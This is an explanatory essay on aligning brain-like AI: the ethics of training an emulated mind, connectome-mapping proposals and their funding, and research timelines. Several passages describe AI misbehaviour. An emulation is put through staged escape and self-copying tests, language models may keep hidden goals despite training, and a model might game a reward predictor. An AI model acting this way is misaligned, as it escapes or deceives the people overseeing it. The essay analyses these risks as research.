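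The company then tests her values. It makes her believe she has escaped and gives her chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her and try again. An automated process links unaligned thoughts with stress, anxiety or fear until she stops having them. This stage lasts about 10 million subjective years but takes just under two years of calendar time. The company then tests many copies together for about 10 billion more subjective years.

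Bradley and Saad use Emma's case, which they don't offer as a prediction, to identify ten ways in which an alignment process could wrong a system that matters morally. Developers could create the system for use, destroy unwanted versions and make it suffer. They could also deceive, brainwash, surveil and confine it, or limit its abilities. Its owners could exploit its labour and give it no political voice.

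Several of these wrongs are also standard safety measures. Bradley and Saad count gradual increases in capability as a form of stunting, because developers hold back or undo abilities for reasons that don't benefit Emma. Keeping backups could reduce the number of minds developers destroy, but it would increase the number they wrongfully create.

The company might argue that Emma's life contains enough pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad reply that a gift doesn't undo a theft, and that pleasure for a later copy can't compensate an earlier copy that the company has deleted. The company could also argue that a less ethical rival would treat emulations worse if it built them first. But if every company reasoned this way, they would all help create the race they feared.

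The company could also try to make Emma want to serve. Some philosophers think it would be permissible to create a being that wholeheartedly wants to serve from the start of its life. But the company can't write Emma's values directly, so it would have to mistreat earlier versions of her to produce a willing one. Emma couldn't consent in advance to the process that produces her consent, and she couldn't give informed consent while the company was deceiving her.

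All of this assumes that Emma has interests, but some theories hold that only living things can be conscious. Bradley and Saad think one could reasonably give an emulation at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They think it would be unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that its interests are at least comparable to a person's. Even at 1%, 10 million subjective years of training would amount to an expected 100,000 years in the life of someone who mattered as much as a human.

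Bradley and Saad apply the same argument to advanced successors of today's language models, so de novo AI doesn't avoid the problem. But the concern is harder to dismiss for an emulation, because it resembles brains we know are conscious. The concern is much weaker for a model of a fly's motion circuit. The more complete a copy of the brain is, the more reason developers have to expect human values, but also to avoid the methods they would use to check for those values.

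Mistreatment could also make a human-like system more dangerous. People get angry at those who imprison and deceive them, and in Byrnes's model, someone who repeatedly causes harm comes to seem like an enemy. A system with a complete set of human drives would react the same way unless its developers suppressed the reaction, which would alter the human character that was supposed to make the system trustworthy. Bradley and Saad recommend delaying such systems until people have resolved these problems, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

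## Which will be understood first, how the brain learns or what it wants?

Developers can give an AI system human drives only after researchers work out what those drives are. If somebody discovers the cortex's learning algorithm before then, the first brain-like AGI may learn as well as a person but want whatever its builders chose to reward. In Byrnes's terms, researchers would understand the Learning Subsystem while much of the Steering Subsystem was still not understood.

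Understanding the drives first would be safer, because that knowledge does little to make a system more capable. A programmer who knew exactly how the hypothalamus produces sympathy would still need a brain-like learning system to add it to, whereas a company that already had the learning system could use it immediately with any convenient reward function. If the drives were understood by then, the company could choose to build them in, though it wouldn't have to.

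Byrnes's account of the field suggests that, by default, researchers will understand how the brain learns before they understand what it wants, which is the dangerous order. Building this kind of AGI requires knowing how to make a system pursue a reward, so somebody will eventually work that out. But people can build it without knowing which rewards produce kindness, and he says practically everyone in reinforcement learning ignores that question. Researchers may never answer it unless they set out to.

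### Where the money goes

In June 2026, investors put $500 million into Flourish, a start-up that studies the brain to design new kinds of AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), the deal valued the company at $2.5 billion, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the money. Flourish plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, groups of neurons that may play a key role in how the cortex processes information. One of its neuroscientists has said the data should help them discover the brain's "core algorithm". The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

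SiliconANGLE lists Flourish's aims as lower energy use, continuous learning and training on less data, though a news story about a funding round is a poor guide to a company's plans for safety. Flourish says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that by more than a factor of ten. Continuous learning would make AI more capable. Adam Marblestone, a neurotechnology researcher, wrote in Asterisk that no current AI learns fully continuously, because a model's store of knowledge is fixed once training ends.

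The critic of emulation research says another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and about as much funding. The critic expects such groups to quickly adopt any cheaper or more accurate way to study how the brain works.

Publicly funded brain mapping has also favoured the cortex. The US government's MICrONS project mapped about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and GeekWire reports that one aim was to inspire new designs for machine learning. The map has already revealed some wiring rules. For example, certain inhibitory neurons connect only to particular types of cell. Mariela Petkova, a Harvard biophysicist who did not work on the project, said in The New York Times (2025) that such rules show the brain is much less messy than people thought. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to inspect a copied cortex, but it should also help those trying to extract the cortex's algorithm.

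### A proposal to map the drives

Marblestone and Payne proposed a project aimed at the other subsystem in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (August 2025). They point out that researchers have not mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal, and that the pieces of cortex mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

They want the US Congress to spend $150 million over five years on complete connectomes of five small mammals. About $50 million would pay for microscopes, robots and data storage, and the rest for staff, supplies and computing. The work would go to a focused research organisation, a temporary non-profit that hires a full-time team to build one thing and then closes. The plan has a target for each year:

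| Year | Planned result |
|---|---|
| 1 | A pilot map of ten cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain |
| 2 | A complete male mouse connectome, labelled with cell types and major neurotransmitters |
| 3 | Labelled reward circuits, and an online viewer for AI laboratories |
| 4 | Three more species, and a public event to search for steering circuits |
| 5 | Finished datasets, and a facility open to other users |

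The five brains would come from a male and a female mouse, a pair-bonding prairie vole, a highly territorial tree shrew and a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies. A circuit that all the animals share might support a basic function, while one found only in the vole might help with bonding. But voles and mice differ in many ways besides their social lives, and one vole brain isn't enough to tell which features are typical of voles. E11 Bio (2024), which Payne leads, itself argues that understanding the diversity of brains will require many comparisons between connectomes.

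The budget depends on the cost of mapping a brain falling steeply, to about $30 million. E11 Bio estimated in 2024 that mapping one mouse brain with existing electron microscopy would cost more than the entire Human Genome Project. It said a major cost was proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing of neurons. Marblestone and Payne expect new light microscopes, chemical methods that physically enlarge the tissue, and protein labels for individual neurons to make mapping much cheaper. They know this technology well but have a stake in it, since both run organisations devoted to this kind of work. The second-year target looks ambitious too. When the MICrONS papers came out in 2025, people had not yet checked every connection in a volume about one five-hundredth the size of a mouse brain.

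In *Science*, a report to the president on research policy, Kratsios (2026) cites the proposal and suggests that a "hypothetical X-Lab" could map reward and motivation circuits in several small mammals. X-Labs are independent research teams funded through a new National Science Foundation programme. Kratsios thinks the maps could help researchers study depression, addiction and autism, and give AI developers a biological model for keeping a system's impulses in line with its long-term goals.

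Despite this endorsement, the spending priorities attached to the report list national missions in AI, quantum computing, fusion, space, robotics and semiconductors, but not brain mapping. Neuroscience appears only as one of several fields of basic biology that agencies should support. According to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases “Science: A New Golden Age” Report* (2026), agencies have 90 days to submit plans for carrying out the recommendations, which gives them until about 19 October 2026.

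Some neuroscientists worry about where the money would come from. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*, Jason Shepherd of the University of Utah welcomes large programmes but fears they will displace curiosity-driven research. Jeff Lichtman, a pioneer of connectomics at Harvard, notes that his field began in universities and would never have existed if everyone had been trying to get rich. This matters for alignment because much of what researchers know about individual drives comes from small university laboratories. If the mapping project took money from them, it could slow the research it was meant to help.

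### Does a connectome reveal more about drives than about learning?

Byrnes says he played some role in creating Marblestone and Payne's essay. He defended connectomics in a 2026 exchange with the critic of emulation research. Both think a project to emulate a whole human would probably do harm, but they disagree about mapping on its own.

Byrnes believes the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm everywhere, so researchers can study it in small samples, as they have for decades. There are already tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, as well as the MICrONS map and atlases of the genes active in each type of cell. A connectome records a brain at one moment, so it might in principle reveal what an animal knows, but not how the animal works out something new. Language models are already very good at using existing knowledge.

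He also isn't worried that somebody could get a powerful AI by copying a cortex without understanding it. He says that even the fastest modern computer can't run *Pong*, a video game from 1972, in real time if it has to simulate every transistor. Developers who want a useful artificial cortex will therefore have to understand its logic, and he doubts that a connectome would add much to what they already know.

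He describes the Steering Subsystem, by contrast, as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons with different jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. A small sample can't represent the whole, because each group is different. If evolution fixed most of the wiring, a snapshot should reveal more about how these circuits work than it would in the cortex.

A wiring diagram would still leave a lot out. Byrnes admits that nobody could read off which cells are responsible for compassion, although he has ideas about what to look for. Hormones such as oxytocin can also influence neurons that have no direct connection to the cells that release them. The untrained fly model showed that a circuit can have the right wiring and still fail to carry signals properly.

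The critic gives some weight to the argument that connectomics alone might be safe, but says the human cortex might differ enough from the mouse's to suggest new ideas for AI. Somebody could also use a published mouse connectome to help build an artificial cortex, then enlarge and train it. And a project to map a whole human brain will include the cortex. Researchers could reduce this risk by mapping only the deep structures, which Byrnes estimates make up less than a tenth of the human brain, but they would then miss many of the connections through which those structures train the cortex.

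The critic also generally distrusts proposals that promise a lot of progress on alignment in exchange for a little progress on capabilities. Other researchers have made the same promise, and funders couldn't tell which of them were right. The critic says one of these proposals may be good, but funders who can't tell which one should look elsewhere. Byrnes thinks this history justifies suspicion but not automatic rejection.

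A simple inequality, which neither of them uses, shows what they would have to agree on. The project is worth doing if

$$g > q \times t \times v$$

where $g$ is how much its findings raise the chance of a good outcome, $q$ is the probability that they also speed up AGI, $t$ is the number of years by which AGI then comes sooner, and $v$ is how much each year of delay is worth. The critic offered some rough numbers, saying that a 0.1% better chance of solving alignment would not justify shortening a 30-year pause by two years. Suppose each year of delay adds one percentage point to the chance of a good outcome. If the project were certain to cost two years, it would do twenty times as much harm as good. If it had only a 5% chance of costing two years, the harm and the benefit would be equal. Byrnes thinks the probability of speeding up AGI is low and the benefit much larger, so for him the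 project is clearly worth doing.

The critic's deeper objection is that research on rewards may be safe because it avoids the core of how intelligence works, and may fail to solve alignment for the same reason. It may not explain reflective stability, which is whether a mind keeps its values as it examines and changes itself. Byrnes answers that nobody can guarantee the future choices of the next generation of humans either. The critic replies that we can expect our successors to share our values because they are human, but people who build a new kind of mind must first understand what values are.

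This objection is strongest against a system that can rewrite itself freely. Even then, developers who knew nothing about human drives would be no better able to explain reflective stability, so the objection limits what a map could achieve but doesn't make the map useless.

### Ten cell groups a year

Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of the Steering Subsystem's cell groups each year, in a few specialised laboratories such as those of Catherine Dulac and Dayu Lin. If there are 3,000 groups, characterising them all at that rate would take 300 years, which is why he calls for mass-producing this work.

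Faster methods would help, but so would knowing which groups to study. Byrnes hopes that a connectome would point researchers to the most important ones, where they could then do the same careful experiments as before. The table shows how much each kind of improvement could save:

| Groups that need study | At 10 a year | At 50 a year | At 300 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 300 years | 60 years | 10 years |
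| 600 | 60 years | 12 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 10 years | 2 years | 4 months |

The middle row corresponds to Byrnes's hope of understanding the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour. Nobody knows whether 600 groups would be enough, or whether researchers could identify the right ones in advance. Characterising a group also doesn't show how the groups work together to produce a moral motive. Most of this research uses mice, so researchers would have to check whether people have the same circuits.

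### Compared with the pace of ordinary AI

If Congress funded the mapping project from the start of the US government's 2028 fiscal year, in October 2027, and everything went to plan, the first mouse connectome would be ready in autumn 2029 and all five brains in autumn 2032. Flourish's five years would end in 2031. Byrnes talks about a basic human connectome by around 2040, or 2050 or later if money is short or the technology proves difficult. Researchers might then need years to make sense of it.

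AI built without brain data is advancing much faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a system can complete with 50% reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In January 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months for similar measures. At that rate, AI systems would handle tasks 64 times as long by the time a two-year effort produced its first mouse connectome. The trend may not last, and METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure the most capable systems.

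Forecasts of when general AI will arrive vary widely. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when the mapping project would be about five months old. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. At the present rate, researchers would characterise about 60 more cell groups by then, or 2% of 3,000. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050, using a demanding definition of general AI and assuming that it arrives this century. By then, researchers would characterise about 240 more groups, or 8%.

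Byrnes thinks there is a somewhat less than even chance that superintelligence is more than 20 years away, while the critic thinks that is more likely than not. The map would take decades to produce and interpret, so Byrnes wants to start now in case there is time to use it. Another participant in the discussion thought connectomics was more likely to help with alignment than with capabilities, but unlikely to help much with either because other kinds of AI are advancing so quickly.

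Progress in AI could also speed up brain mapping, for instance by reducing the need for proofreading. Jain and Lichtman, in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect AI to account for much of the field's further progress, including simulations of neural circuits. But AI may help more with the cortex than with the drives. An AI system could search for the cortex's algorithm in data that researchers have already published, whereas research on drives still requires new brain maps and experiments on living animals, which take time however good the software is. Faster progress in AI could therefore widen the gap between what people know about learning and what they know about motivation.

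### Could other kinds of AI use the drives?

If ordinary AI becomes generally capable before anyone understands the cortex, the order of discovery in neuroscience will matter less. Research on drives could still be useful, and Marblestone and Payne want it to help developers build prosocial circuits into the most advanced AI models. Developers now train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Marblestone and Payne argue that this changes a model's outward behaviour but seems to leave any hidden goals unchanged. In mammals, by contrast, structures deep in the brain produce several reward signals, which sometimes compete.

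Marblestone writes in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered two of the three main ingredients of a learning system, its architecture and its learning rule, but have barely explored the third, its training signals. If he is right, developers already know how to make a system learn but know much less about what to reward, so the dangerous order has partly come about without neuroscience.

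AI developers could borrow the brain's arrangement without copying a cortex. For example, they might train small predictors on a language model's internal activity to detect another person's distress, then use a fixed rule to turn the predictions into a reward. The emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found suggest that a model already contains patterns such a predictor could use.

The result would still differ from the brain. In Byrnes's account, Anna's predictor keeps learning from her displeasure, which corrects its mistakes. A language model has no obvious equivalent to that displeasure, so its developers would have to supply the right answers. The model might also learn to produce internal activity that satisfied the predictor without treating anyone better. The reward would stop shaping the model when training ended, whereas human drives keep working throughout life.

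Marblestone says researchers would probably need large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years to get results. He adds that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to superintelligence.

Researchers could test some ideas before any of the maps exist. Byrnes thinks that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in a play fight, and researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. A programmer could write a simple version of that rule today and add it to the rewards of an ordinary game-playing agent. The agent might learn to play gently with others, or it might hurt them as soon as that earned a higher score. Either result would be evidence about a very simple agent, but researchers could have it within months.
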